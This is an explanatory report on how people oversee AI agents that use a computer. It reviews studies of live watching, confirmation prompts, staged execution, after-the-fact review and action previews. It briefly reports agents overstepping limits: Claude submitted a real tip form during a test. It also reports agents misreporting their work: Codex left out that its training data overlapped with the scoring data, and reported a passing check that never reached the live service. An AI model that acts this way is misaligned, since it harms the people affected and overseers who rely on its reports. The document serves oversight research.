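Other safeguards further reduce the value of a live view. If a confirmation prompt already stops half of the serious mistakes, only half are left for the person watching. That person may also catch a smaller share of the remaining mistakes, because a mistake overlooked in a prompt may be just as hard to see on the page.

Money is a poor measure of some losses. A false accusation or a leaked diagnosis may matter more to the person it concerns than any sum the user would enter in the formula. Because that person is often someone other than the user, a user who weighs only their own losses will watch the agent too little. The family of the Philadelphia victim, for example, had no part in Anthropic's test.

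### Do confirmation prompts and undo make watching unnecessary?

For a known, clearly marked step such as a payment, a confirmation prompt is usually a better safeguard than a live view. The prompt takes a few seconds to read, and it stops the agent until the user answers, so the user doesn't have to be watching at the right moment.

An approval prompt lets the user check only what it displays. Foma (2026), an AI agent with its own blog, wrote that approving a step in ChatGPT Work is different from having a record of every field the agent submitted. A customer might approve "Pay €18" without learning which address or phone number the agent sent with the payment.

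The system also has to recognise an irreversible step before taking it, and the Philadelphia test shows how a rule can miss one. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic had barred Claude from logins, new accounts, purchases, entering personal data and submitting "anything destructive". The list covers most of what people worry about, but it did not rule out submitting forms. Novaknown reports that Anthropic thinks Claude was producing example content for its task. A prompt that appeared only before "destructive" actions might never have appeared, because an ordinary tip form does not look destructive.

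Websites add to the difficulty. A button marked "Continue" may open another page or place the order, and a site tool's name can be just as ambiguous. Some information also arrives too late to help. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* notes that a tool's state may become visible only after a successful call.

Even a good detector will miss some steps in a long job. Suppose it recognises 95% of irreversible steps and its misses are independent. In a task with two such steps, the chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.95², or about 10%. With 20, the chance is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. These figures are also illustrative, and most of the missed steps would be harmless because the agent would have carried them out correctly.

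Developers can reverse the rule, so that the agent asks before any action not known to be harmless. This would have caught the tip form, but the agent would also interrupt the user for every newsletter box and search field that nobody had listed as harmless. Zhang and colleagues list excessive confirmations as a disruption to people's work.

Undo lets the user reverse even mistakes that nobody predicted, for example by restoring a deleted file from a bin or cancelling an email during a few seconds' delay before it is sent. But the user has to notice the mistake in time, and the website has to offer the feature. Undo also works much better for files and bookings than for messages that someone has already read, because the reader will remember them.

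Staged execution avoids that problem by delaying the effects until the user approves them. The agent prepares everything, such as a full basket, a draft email or a list of files to delete, and the user reviews it all at once. A scheduled message works similarly, because the sender can cancel it before the set time. The pizza customer could check the size, address and total together on a static page, which is easier than catching each one as it goes by.

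Staging has gaps of its own:

- **Typed data.** If the agent prepares an order by typing into the live site, the disclosure happens during the preparation. The agent would have to keep the phone number out of the form until the review.
- **Delay.** The last seat on a flight may go while the order waits for approval.
- **Dependent steps.** Someone who wants the cheapest of three plumbers needs the agent to send three messages and read the replies before it can prepare a booking.

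Users can also limit the damage before the agent starts. A prepaid card with €20 on it prevents the agent from spending more than that on a pizza, and deleting the old office address from the pizzeria account prevents the agent from selecting it by mistake. Participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues took similar precautions, restricting what they gave the agent or running it on an isolated system. These precautions take a few minutes to set up once, whereas users would have to spend time watching every order.

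Watching is most useful for tasks where none of these alternatives fits, such as a live chat with an airline about a cancelled flight. Each message takes effect as soon as the agent sends it and depends on the airline's last reply, so the agent can't prepare the conversation in advance. If the agent asked for approval before every message, the user would end up doing most of the work. A person following the chat could see the airline offer a voucher and step in before the agent accepts it in place of a refund.

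## Do people who watch an agent prevent more harm?

Someone who watches an agent chat with an airline could stop it from accepting the voucher, but may not do so. In the most direct test so far, 22 people did some web tasks themselves and supervised OpenAI's Operator on others. They avoided more traps when supervising. But about half of the improvement came on tasks where Operator avoided the trap even without a supervisor, and people often avoided the other traps by abandoning the task.

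### Twenty-two people and 16 dark patterns

For *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 websites imitating Amazon, Instagram, YouTube and similar services. Each site had one dark pattern and an ordinary task, such as buying paper towels or cancelling a membership. The participants, aged 20 to 59, joined over Zoom for about an hour and did not know the study was about dark patterns. Each did eight tasks alone and eight supervising an agent, using a fictional name, address and password. They could skip any task, and after each one they answered questions about the website and explained their decisions.

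Participants supervised Operator by watching a recording, not a live browser. One panel showed the agent's plan in text and the other showed its actions on the page. Participants could pause the video, let it play on to approve what the agent was doing, or skip the task to object. The recordings let everyone see the same run without waiting for a slow agent, but participants couldn't take over the browser or untick a box themselves. The study therefore measured whether people objected, but didn't test whether they could stop a click in time.

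The table gives the share of people who avoided each trap. The last column comes from an earlier phase, in which Operator did the same tasks without a supervisor.

| Dark pattern | What the website did | Alone | Supervising | Operator without a supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding steps | Put extra screens in the way of a cancellation | 100% | 100% | Avoided it |
| Bait and switch | Made advertisements look like search results | 70.0% | 91.7% | Avoided it |
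| Hiding information | Slipped an extra item into the cart | 70.0% | 100% | Avoided it |
| Visual emphasis | Made the premium plan stand out from the basic one | 90.9% | 100% | Avoided it |
| Bad defaults | Ticked a box agreeing to personalised advertising | 33.3% | 80.0% | Asked the user |
| Emotional manipulation | Added emotional wording to a product | 83.3% | 100% | Avoided it |
| Trick questions | Worded a consent box with several negatives | 45.5% | 81.8% | Asked the user |
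| Choice overload | Buried a privacy setting among many others | 100% | 100% | Avoided it |
| Social proof | Claimed that hundreds had bought a product | 100% | 90.9% | Avoided it |
| Nagging | Kept asking for the user's location | 83.3% | 100% | Avoided it |
| Forced disclosure | Made data sharing a condition of subscribing | 25.0% | 50.0% | Asked the user |
| Scarcity | Claimed that only two items were left | 90.9% | 100% | Avoided it |
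| Forced registration | Blocked comments until the user signed up | 40.0% | 25.0% | Asked the user |
| Hidden information | Put a data-sharing clause deep in the terms | 20.0% | 33.3% | Asked the user |
| Urgency | Showed a countdown timer | 100% | 100% | Avoided it |
| Shaming | Labelled the unsubscribe button "Yes, I am cold-blooded" | 100% | 100% | Avoided it |

Tang and colleagues write that supervision made people less likely to fall for the trap in 14 of the 16 tasks. In their figures, the rate of avoiding the trap rose in ten tasks, was tied at 100% in four, and fell in two, social proof and forced registration.

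The groups behind these percentages are small, apparently 10 to 12 people each. Each participant met a given trap only once, either alone or as a supervisor. The largest gap was for bad defaults, where 4 of 12 people avoided the trap when working alone and 8 of 10 did as supervisors. Chance would produce a gap that big about 4% of the time, so one such result among 16 traps would not be surprising. For forced registration, the rate fell from 4 of 10 to 3 of 12, but it would have risen if two more supervisors had avoided the trap. The decline for social proof and the increases for visual emphasis and scarcity each depend on one person.

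The totals are more convincing. Together, the participants avoided 127 of 176 traps alone (72%) and 148 of 176 as supervisors (84%).

### How much of the improvement came from Operator?

Operator did best of the six agents that Tang and colleagues tested without supervision. It avoided 11 of the 16 traps and stopped to ask the user at the other five. The researchers chose it for the human experiment so that supervisors wouldn't look good merely by correcting a weak agent, but this left supervisors with little to correct.

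On the 11 traps that Operator avoided, supervisors succeeded in 119 of 121 cases, and people working alone succeeded in 109 of 121. In the paper-towel task, all 12 supervisors avoided the extra item, while 3 of 10 people working alone failed to remove it. Letting the video play counted as approval, so if the recording showed Operator avoiding the trap, as it had in the earlier test, a supervisor who wasn't watching would have done just as well.

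The agents don't seem to have avoided these traps on purpose. They rarely mentioned the manipulation in their reasoning, and they often took the first or cheapest product, which happened to be safe. GPT-4o, for example, passed over a product with emotional wording and explained that it was "selecting the first item with a reasonable price". If the products had been in a different order, the same habit might have led it into the trap.

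Supervisors probably contributed more on the other five traps, where they avoided the trap in 29 of 55 cases, compared with 18 of 55 for people working alone. When Operator worked without a supervisor, the researchers counted the outcome as safe if it asked the user a question, since it had not yet agreed to anything. When supervisors made the decision, they fell for the trap in 26 of the 55 cases. According to Tang and colleagues, participants almost always examined the agent's action when it asked them to confirm, so inattention can't fully explain their mistakes.

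A weaker agent would have given supervisors more to do. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, noticed a duplicate item in the cart and went to the checkout anyway. Someone who saw the cart could have corrected this, but would have started from a worse position than a person shopping alone.

*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2026) tested agents on 700 web tasks with dark patterns, 100 of them from real websites. The patterns steered agents in more than 70% of the tasks, compared with an average of 31% for people. At those rates, a supervisor would have to catch about 56% of the agent's failures to do as well as someone who did the task alone. Newer agents may be harder to mislead, which would lower this threshold.

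### Ending the task

Supervisors often avoided a trap by ending the task when the agent did something they didn't expect. For instance, some objected because the agent accepted a site's terms and conditions without scrolling through them. This kept them from agreeing to a hidden clause, even if they didn't know it was there.

For three of the patterns (forced registration, forced disclosure and hidden information), participants could succeed only by ending the task. The site with forced registration blocked comments until the user created an account, so the study counted anyone who went on to comment as having fallen for the trap. But some people may have thought it reasonable to create an account to comment. One participant remarked that some websites require login details. The low scores for these three patterns therefore partly measure how willing people were to give up on the task.

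Participants also lost unusually little by giving up. They were using invented details, they would never receive the paper towels, and their hourly pay was the same whether or not they finished. A person who really wants to subscribe to a video channel has more reason to continue. Tang and colleagues don't report how many traps people avoided by quitting and how many they avoided while finishing the task, so it isn't clear how often supervision led to a completed task without the harm.

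The participants' explanations also suggest that many successes involved little oversight. Tang and colleagues sorted the explanations by theme. The most common theme for successful supervision, with 20 mentions, was that the agent had chosen what the participant would have chosen. Not noticing the dark pattern because of the video's pace or the limited view had 17 mentions, and disagreeing with the agent and wanting to correct it had only 9. When participants worked alone, 22 explanations of success involved recognising that the site was trying to deceive them, a theme not listed for supervised tasks.

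In their study of coding agents, Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish perceived, behavioural and effective oversight. Perceived oversight is people's own view of how carefully and successfully they checked the agent's work. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly do to seek or weigh evidence beyond the agent's first output. Effective oversight also requires them to identify the problem and deal with it. A supervisor who stops the agent because it skipped the terms has shown behavioural oversight and avoided the harm, but hasn't identified the clause. If the agent scrolled to the bottom of the terms on another site before accepting the same clause, this supervisor would have no reason to object.

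### Attentional tunnelling and divided attention

Supervisors noticed less of each website than people who used it themselves. Tang and colleagues attribute this to attentional tunnelling, in which supervisors focused narrowly on the path the agent chose. Four participants said they looked only at the product the agent selected, so they missed scarcity claims or emotional wording on the others. Two more looked only at the tab the agent opened. Another participant said of the products the agent had not clicked, "I did not even see other ones."

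This can lead to a poor choice even without a dark pattern. One participant accepted the trash bags the agent had picked. When the participant returned to the website later, they realised that the bags might be a smaller size and that they would have chosen something else.

Some of this tunnelling may come from the display rather than the viewer's attention. The participants watched a video, so they couldn't scroll down, open another product, or notice page elements that never appeared in the recording. A streamed live view has the same limitation until the user takes over.

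Participants said they had noticed no manipulative design in 66% of the tasks they supervised and 59% of the tasks they did alone. This gap is small, and with 176 tasks in each condition, it could easily be chance. The participants' comments are better evidence that tunnelling occurred, but they don't show how common it was.

Eight participants also described having to switch between the plan and the page, and they often missed an action because the page changed while they were reading. Some participants stopped watching the page and relied on the plan alone. In two of the explanations for failed supervision, the person had been concentrating on the agent's text instead of the website. Operator's real interface had the same layout.

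The text was not always worth the effort. Thirteen participants said they had to infer why the agent had made a choice. "I assume (it's) the cheapest one...correct?" one of them asked about a product. People who are working out what the agent is trying to do have less attention left for the page, and a wrong guess may reassure them.

Tang and colleagues recommend showing the agent's reasons on the web page itself, for example by highlighting what it has read and marking ticked boxes or scarcity claims. They did not test this idea. It would spare people from switching between panels, but it could narrow their attention further if they stopped looking at anything the agent hadn't highlighted.

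### Exposure and correction

Supervision can reduce harm in two ways. It can make the agent less likely to take a problematic action, which reduces exposure, or it can help people stop or reverse such an action, which is correction. The harm that remains depends on both:

share of tasks with uncorrected harm = exposure × (1 − correction)

Suppose, for illustration, that an agent takes a problematic action in 40% of tasks and people correct 25% of those actions. Harm then remains in 30% of tasks. If the agent took problematic actions in only 20% of tasks, harm would remain in 15% at the same correction rate. To get the same result through correction alone, people would have to correct about 63% of the problematic actions. It therefore matters whether a form of supervision makes problematic actions rarer or helps people correct more of them.

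Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, examined both with 48 participants in a live web environment. Chen had also co-led the dark-pattern study. The new experiment compared four oversight strategies, which differed in how the person and the agent divided the work and how closely the person was involved. Some of the strategies were based on a plan.

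The choice of strategy affected how often agents took problematic actions more reliably than it affected how well people corrected them. Agents took such actions less often with the plan-based strategies, but people were not correspondingly better at intervening once one became visible. No strategy scored best on every subjective measure.

A plan could reduce exposure by letting the user settle a question before the agent reaches it. If the pizza customer reads "deliver to the saved address" in a plan, they might replace it with their home address, and the agent wouldn't use their old office address at checkout. This would protect the customer even if they weren't watching when the agent filled in the form. But it only works for problems that someone can foresee, and a customer who has forgotten about the old address might approve the plan unchanged.

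The result for correction doesn't necessarily mean that people with a plan were worse supervisors. A plan may prevent the obvious mistakes and leave the ones hardest to recognise, so people would correct a smaller share of the remaining problems even if they paid just as much attention. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare how people responded to the same problematic action under each strategy.

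Chen and colleagues also looked into why people didn't intervene. People needed a control, but they also had to recognise, while the agent was working, that a moment called for their judgment. A problematic action can be in plain view without looking like a decision. The old office address, for example, looks like any of the hundreds of completed fields the customer has already seen.

The explanations for failed supervision in the dark-pattern study fit this account. Four were that the participant was used to such steps from other websites, and another four were that the agent had done what the participant would have done. A bigger or sharper picture would have changed nothing in these eight cases. Two other explanations were that participants felt pressured to share personal information because they saw no alternative. They had apparently recognised the problem but needed another way to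 finish the task.

### The same run, watched live or checked at the end

Neither experiment shows whether people prevent more harm by watching an agent live than by checking its finished result. Tang and colleagues compared people who supervised an agent with people who worked alone, and Chen and colleagues compared different ways of supervising. Participants in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* had a live view, but they could also read the trace and the final answer, so that study can't isolate the effect of watching live either.

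A direct test would give two groups of people the same agent runs. One group would watch live and could stop the agent. The other would see only the finished result and could cancel the order, return the goods or write to the recipient of a message. The researchers would measure the harm that remained in each group and the time people spent. Some runs would have to be free of mistakes. Otherwise, a person who stopped every task would get a perfect score.

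Such a test would also need more people than the existing studies had. If each person judged one run, it would need about 93 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 50% and 70% at the usual 5% significance level. In the dark-pattern study, no more than 12 people supervised any one task.

In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) made a similar comparison with AI models as the supervisors. The agents issued refunds, cancelled orders, sent emails and corrected stock records in the simulated back office of an online shop. The researchers could restore the simulation to any earlier point, change one action and let the agent continue from there.

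In the live condition, the simulation paused before each irreversible action and before the agent declared the task complete. The supervising model received a record of the run so far and the pending action, and it could replace one action per run. It wasn't told whether the run would fail. In a separate test afterwards, the same model received the complete record of a failed run, was told that the run had failed, and could replace any one action.

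The score is the agent's success rate after the replacement minus its success rate when it repeated its original action from the same point. This removes the cases in which the agent would have recovered anyway. Four models took both tests on the same 62 failing runs:

| Supervising model | Improvement after the run | Improvement live | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 45.2 points | 30.6 points | −14.5 |
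| GPT-6 Luna | 37.1 points | 32.9 points | −4.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 47.1 points | 45.5 points | −1.6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32.3 points | 35.5 points | +3.2 |

Only the difference for GPT-6.1 Sol was statistically significant. GPT-6.1 Sol had intervened live in all 62 failing runs, but it tended to do so early. In 40% of the runs, it intervened before the step it identified as decisive when it saw the whole record. In 81% of cases, it made the agent read a document or an order instead of correcting the pending action. The agent could then repeat its mistake later, when the supervisor had no intervention left.

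The other supervising models also intervened in nearly every failing run, but their best average improvement was 45.5 points. Noticing that a run needs help is evidently easier than choosing the right correction, even for a model that reads every step. A person watching a browser would face a similar problem if they could tell an order was going wrong but didn't know which field to change.

Despite the similar scores for the other three models, waiting until the end could still have drawbacks in real use. In the simulation, a supervisor could go back to the moment before a refund or an email, which a real customer can't do. The supervisor also knew that the run had failed, which is often not clear from a finished result.

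The live condition was also easier than watching a browser in some respects. About 71% of the runs in the live test were on course to fail, so mistakes were common. The simulation stopped for the supervisor an average of 17 times per run, which is closer to answering confirmation prompts than to watching an agent that works without pausing.

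## How much do people catch from the finished result?

In three small studies of web tasks, people who checked an agent's work after it had finished caught between 39% and 68% of its wrong answers. The researchers asked participants to look for mistakes and gave all of them a record of the run along with the answer. People who see only the finished result, such as an "order placed" message, and aren't looking for mistakes would presumably catch fewer.

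### A flowchart, citations or a checklist

The first study in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* had shown that people overlooked small errors in Magentic-UI's long text record. For the second, the researchers condensed the record in three ways and asked 12 employees of a large technology firm to judge finished runs. Eight of them had also taken part in the first study. Participants imagined that they had asked Magentic-UI a question, left it to work and come back to an answer. They then decided whether the answer was right or wrong, or whether they had too little information to confirm it. They saw the run in three forms:

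- **Flowchart.** A diagram of the agent's main actions in order.
- **Citation.** A written justification of the answer, with links from names and actions to the evidence.
- **Specification.** A checklist of requirements the answer had to meet, followed by the agent's assumptions, such as that a family buying museum passes would bring no guests.

Each version linked to screenshots with the relevant part highlighted, and participants could always open the full trace.

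| Display | Wrong answers identified | Right answers accepted | Average time on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 7 minutes 7 seconds |
| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 4 minutes 54 seconds |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 9 minutes 2 seconds |

People caught the most errors with the specification, but the display may not have been the reason. Each display had its own three questions, two with wrong answers and one with a right answer, so the flowchart may have had harder ones. Participants also spent longest on the specification and went back to the full trace most often with it (eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations). Even if the questions were equally hard, a gap of six answers out of 23 would arise by chance about 14% of the time.

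On average, participants liked the specification best and Magentic-UI's full interface least. But when the researchers asked eight of them which would best help them check an answer, the full interface came first because of its detail.

### When the process looks reasonable

Six participants accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed sensible. One of them wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." The evidence shown reassured others, although it came only from the pages the agent had chosen to visit.

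Judging the process can work when the agent has skipped a step. One participant caught an error because the agent had never checked whether the writer of a review had a child. Judging the process works less well when the agent has taken every step but done one wrong.

*HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit on Apartments.com. The agent opens the site, searches, applies the student filter, sorts by price and returns an address. A flowchart of these actions would look right, but the agent searched in Highland Park, a different city in Michigan.

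A live view could reassure people in the same way, since it also shows one sensible step after another. Two participants in the Microsoft study suggested an animated live view as an intuitive way to present the process. A person watching the apartment search might see the right website and filter and conclude that the agent knew what it was doing.

However, the live view would also show "Highland Park" in the location box, which a flowchart might leave out. The 39% for the flowchart is therefore a poor estimate of what people would catch by watching. To benefit from the extra detail, the viewer would have to compare the location with the request and also judge whether searching and sorting was a good plan.

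Hiding the process did not solve the problem either. Some participants found the specification disjointed because they couldn't tell how the agent had reached its answer. One also had trouble checking the citations, which could present the steps in reverse order. This participant normally looked for an early error because it would make everything after it suspect.

### Faster and more confident, but hardly more accurate

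For the third study, the researchers built an interface that combined the specification with the full trace. It marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, listed the agent's assumptions, and linked both to the relevant text and screenshots. They compared it with a copy of Magentic-UI's usual trace, without the live browser.

Twelve new participants from the same kind of firm each judged eight answers, four with each interface. Half of the answers were wrong. This time the researchers balanced the tasks and the order of the interfaces. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could use a web browser freely.

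The researchers reported the differences as Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations. This puts seconds and confidence ratings on the same scale:

g = J × (average with new interface − average with old interface) / standard deviation

When participants correctly identified a wrong answer, they took 229.6 seconds on average with the new interface and 270.8 with the old one. The standard deviation was about 61.7 seconds. The effect size, g, is the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation, then multiplied by J, a correction slightly below 1 because small samples tend to exaggerate differences. Here J is about 0.97, so g = 0.97 × (−41.2 / 61.7), or −0.65. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

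| Measure | Old interface | New interface | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Accuracy on all answers | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

With only 12 people, all three estimates are imprecise. The intervals for time and accuracy include zero, so the new interface may not have improved either. The interval for confidence barely excludes zero.

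The published averages also imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. Accuracy was slightly higher with the new interface only because participants wrongly rejected none of the right answers, compared with two with the old one. If a user with the same catch rate reviewed 100 answers, ten of them wrong, about five wrong answers would get through. The number could well be higher, because people tend to miss more errors when errors are rare.

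With the new interface, participants were more confident when they accepted a wrong answer (4.8) than when they caught one (4.2). The green tick beside each completed requirement may have contributed. The researchers added the ticks by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement received one even if the trace wrongly recorded it as met. Participants also tended to check things with a clear answer, such as arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

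Letting participants use a browser freely may have hidden a benefit of the new interface, because many of them did the task themselves. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life.

### Checking the answer on the web page

HANSEL, the tool that Zhang, Hwang and Nam built, makes it easier to redo part of a task. After a run, a language model picks out the pages the agent relied on. HANSEL then reopens them as working web pages, restores the agent's searches and filters, and highlights the evidence in red. A user who notices "Highland Park" can change it to Detroit and see the new results at once.

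The researchers tested HANSEL with 14 people, who each checked eight answers, four of which were wrong. Participants used HANSEL for half of the answers and an ordinary chat interface, with the answer and links to its sources, for the other half. Both versions included a step-by-step trace. Participants had to submit the correct answer, which is harder than noticing that something is wrong.

Participants corrected 19 of 28 wrong answers with HANSEL (68%) and 17 of 28 without it (61%). The difference in overall accuracy was not statistically significant. With HANSEL, participants took an average of 130 seconds to reach a correct answer, compared with 168 without it. They were also more confident with it (6.1 out of 7, compared with 4.8). Zhang and colleagues did not report confidence separately for the errors people missed, so it isn't clear whether HANSEL made people more confident when they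 were wrong.

Some participants treated the reopened pages as a starting point for their own search. Others mainly checked that the agent had taken the expected actions and accepted the answer without examining whether those actions were correct. Without HANSEL, people often repeated the agent's work in their own browser, and one reapplied its sorting and filters step by step. Repeating the work is a good way to find mistakes, but it takes much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

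### Looking busy and feeling sure

The coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues shows in more detail how people miss mistakes in finished work. Each of the 36 participants encountered two defects that the automatic checks did not catch. Over both rounds, participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 usable cases (39%). Besides gaze, the researchers recorded messages, tests, edits, typing and heart rate, and asked participants how confident and how thorough they had been.

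One task was to calculate what each club member owed after charges, refunds and cancellations. The agent's program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the task's example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily expose this error. But a participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would see it at once, because the balance should be zero.

The researchers followed all 71 cases to see where people's checks fell short:

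- In 65 cases, participants did more than run the required automatic check.
- In 40, they examined a risk connected with the task's requirements.
- In 35, they produced evidence that could reveal the defect.
- In 30, they recognised it.
- In 26, they then fixed it. They fixed two more defects by other routes.

Activity was a poor sign of effective oversight. Many participants reran an existing example or asked the agent to check its own code, which gave them little new evidence. In five cases, participants had evidence that revealed the defect but didn't realise what it meant. Those who fixed a defect typed no faster than those who missed it, and they spent a larger share of the task not typing (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking.

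Confidence was no better a guide. In a task about merging overlapping class times, only one of 12 participants fixed the defect, yet the group's average confidence was 4.1 out of 5. People's ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative when the researchers compared each person with themselves. The 16 participants who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, almost a point more thorough on the task where they fixed the defect.

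The same problem can arise with browsing. A confirmation page is like a passed automatic check, because it shows that the site accepted the order but not that the order was right. The pizza customer could ask the agent whether everything went well, check that the total is under €20, and feel they had checked thoroughly without looking at the delivery address.

The 39% figure doesn't transfer to browsing. Programmers can rerun code with invented inputs, but a customer can't keep placing the same order to test it. On the other hand, many web tasks take less skill to check than these programs did, and skill mattered in the study. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners 17%.

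### Choices missing from the report

An answer is harder to check when it depends on an assumption the agent doesn't mention. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Magentic-UI consistently assumed that a family lived in Washington State when it calculated the price of passes to the Seattle Children's Museum, but consistently assumed the opposite for the Seattle Aquarium. The museum lists all its prices on one page, while the aquarium's site requires visitors to tick a box to claim residency. The agent seems to have taken the easiest path through each site. A user who received only the amount saved would have no reason to suspect that the agent had made either assumption.

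*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studied such choices in software projects by running OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, on five research tasks based on documented failures. In one, Codex reported that a new version of a classifier was 3.3 percentage points more accurate. It didn't mention that the extra training data included examples derived from the data used to score the classifier, much like letting a student practise on the exam questions. In another, Codex reported that a check of a live online service had passed, although the check could pass using a stored reply, without contacting the service.

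Even a full disclosure can come too late. In a third task, the instructions did not specify whether to prioritize accuracy or recall, which is the share of relevant cases that a classifier finds. Codex chose the version with higher accuracy, which reduced recall from 100% to 33%. It explained in its final response that it had assumed accuracy mattered more, but by then it had delivered the configuration.

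The researchers repeated the tasks with a review tool that made Codex examine its plan and the evidence before reporting. Codex then disclosed the important issue in all five. They ran each version only once, on tasks they had chosen because of known problems, so the comparison doesn't show how often agents' reports omit such choices.

Their main test, AgentMonBench, measures whether AI models can find these choices when they review another agent's work. It has three sets of 100 examples:

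- **SpecGAP** removes requirements from a project's description. The reviewing model has to identify decisions in the code that the description no longer covers.
- **SilentSwap** changes five documented behaviours in each project without making the existing tests fail.
- **FeedbackTrace** uses real sessions in which a user later objected to something the agent had done. The reviewing model sees only what happened before the objection.

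The task in FeedbackTrace is the closest to reading a full trace. Its records average about 54,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), about the length of a short book. The best of the eight models cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 55% of the sessions. When the researchers grouped related actions in the records, the best result rose to 61%.

Sun and colleagues also examined why three of the models failed with the organised records. In every failure on FeedbackTrace, the material the model received included the relevant events. A complete record did not ensure that the models would recognise that a particular choice mattered. People may be better at recognising choices that matter to them, but they are less likely to read the whole record.

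An agent can also fail to mention that it did no research. Zhang and colleagues describe a user who asked an agent for the wheelchair-accessible bar closest to a museum in Philadelphia. The agent did not base its answer on any web page it had visited, and its reasoning included "Answering using domain knowledge". The answer could still have been correct, but the user would need the trace to find out that it had no source to check.

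### Results, traces and replays

The records that remain after a run preserve different things. The table uses the apartment search as an example.

| Record | When it becomes available | What it preserves | What it shows of the wrong location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished result | When the agent finishes | Whatever the agent reports | Perhaps only a street address |
| Source links | Usually with the result | The pages' web addresses, often without filters or searches | Perhaps the site's home page |
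| Full trace | During the run and afterwards | Actions, stated reasons and often screenshots | A search for Highland Park among the other steps |
| Replay | Usually after the session | What was on the screen, as video or a series of screenshots | "Highland Park" in the location box, if it was in view |

A full trace preserves the most information, but most of it doesn't help a person check the answer. Zhang and colleagues analysed 96 runs, which averaged about 12 steps across five page visits. Only about three of those steps and two of those pages contained evidence needed to verify the answer. The other steps were mostly scrolling, opening home pages and failed attempts.

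A replay may not be available immediately. Cloudflare, which hosts remote browsers, releases a recording only after the browser session closes, and a session can stay open for a while after the last command. Some products have let people look back sooner. Users of the now-withdrawn ChatGPT agent could scrub back through the live video, according to Shape of AI, a catalogue of interface designs.

Replays also differ in how much of the screen's history they keep. Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a product for building agents, offers a series of screenshots instead of continuous video. A log records the type, time and screen position of each action, along with the websites, applications and login credentials the agent used. A reviewer could learn from the log that the agent had signed in to an account, even if no screenshot showed it.

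A page reopened in HANSEL is easier to correct than a screenshot but less reliable as a record, because HANSEL repeats the agent's actions on the current website, where the price may have changed or the apartment may no longer be listed. A reviewer who finds a different cheapest apartment would need the original screenshot to tell whether the agent made a mistake or the listings changed.

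## Can a person see an action coming and stop it in time?

A record of a finished run comes too late to stop a payment or an email. An action preview shows what the agent is about to do. A live view provides some previews by accident, such as a completed checkout page that stays on the screen while the agent chooses its next click. Designers also build previews on purpose, and these differ in how much they reveal and how long the user has to object.

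### Five kinds of preview

| Preview | What the pizza customer sees | Time to object | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | "Choose a large margherita, deliver to the saved address" | Until they approve the plan | Which address the site has saved |
| Highlighted button or visible cursor | An outline around "Place order" | Until the agent clicks | What the click will do |
| Proposed click with a delay | The same outline, with a reason | A few seconds | Details elsewhere on the page |
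| Filled form held for approval | The size, address and total | As long as they need | Data the site has already read |
| Simulated next screen | A predicted order page | Depends on the product | Anything the prediction gets wrong |

Reviewing a plan gives the user the most time to step in but the least information, because the agent doesn't yet know what it will find. Magentic-UI lets the user revise its plan before it starts. Mozannar and colleagues tested this on 162 questions from GAIA, a test for AI assistants, with a language model simulating the user. The simulated user was either a more capable model or one with extra information about the task, and its help made the answers more accurate. But Magentic-UI could also ask the simulated user for help when stuck, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from revising the plan.

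People seem to care most about the last moment before an action takes effect. In *Assistant or Actor* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, nearly all participants were dissatisfied with one task because the agent sent an email without showing it to them first. The researchers recommend a preview wherever the agent moves from preparing something to carrying it out, but not at every step, because previews slow the agent down and it can't preview a step that depends on a result it doesn't have yet.

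Frequent checks suit some work better, such as editing spreadsheets, where a user who spots an error one step late can usually still undo it. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) tested an agent that splits its work into steps the user can inspect and change. Sixteen people tried both this agent and an ordinary one. They found errors during the work that the researchers thought a review at the end would have missed.

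### CowPilot's five-second delay

*CowPilot* (Ou, Huq and colleagues, 2025) describes a Chrome extension that gives the user five seconds to object before each of the agent's actions, a design called "suggest-then-execute". The agent highlights the button or field it intends to use and explains why, then goes ahead if the user doesn't object. The user can reject the action or pause the agent, do the next steps by hand, and then press "resume".

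Three of the researchers tried it on 27 tasks from WebArena, a set of imitation websites for testing agents.

| Who did the tasks | Success rate | Average steps by the agent | Average steps by the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 48% | 5.5 | 0 |
| GPT-4o with a person | 95% | 6.4 | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 4% | 7.0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with a person | 81% | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| Person alone | 89% | 0 | 9.9 |

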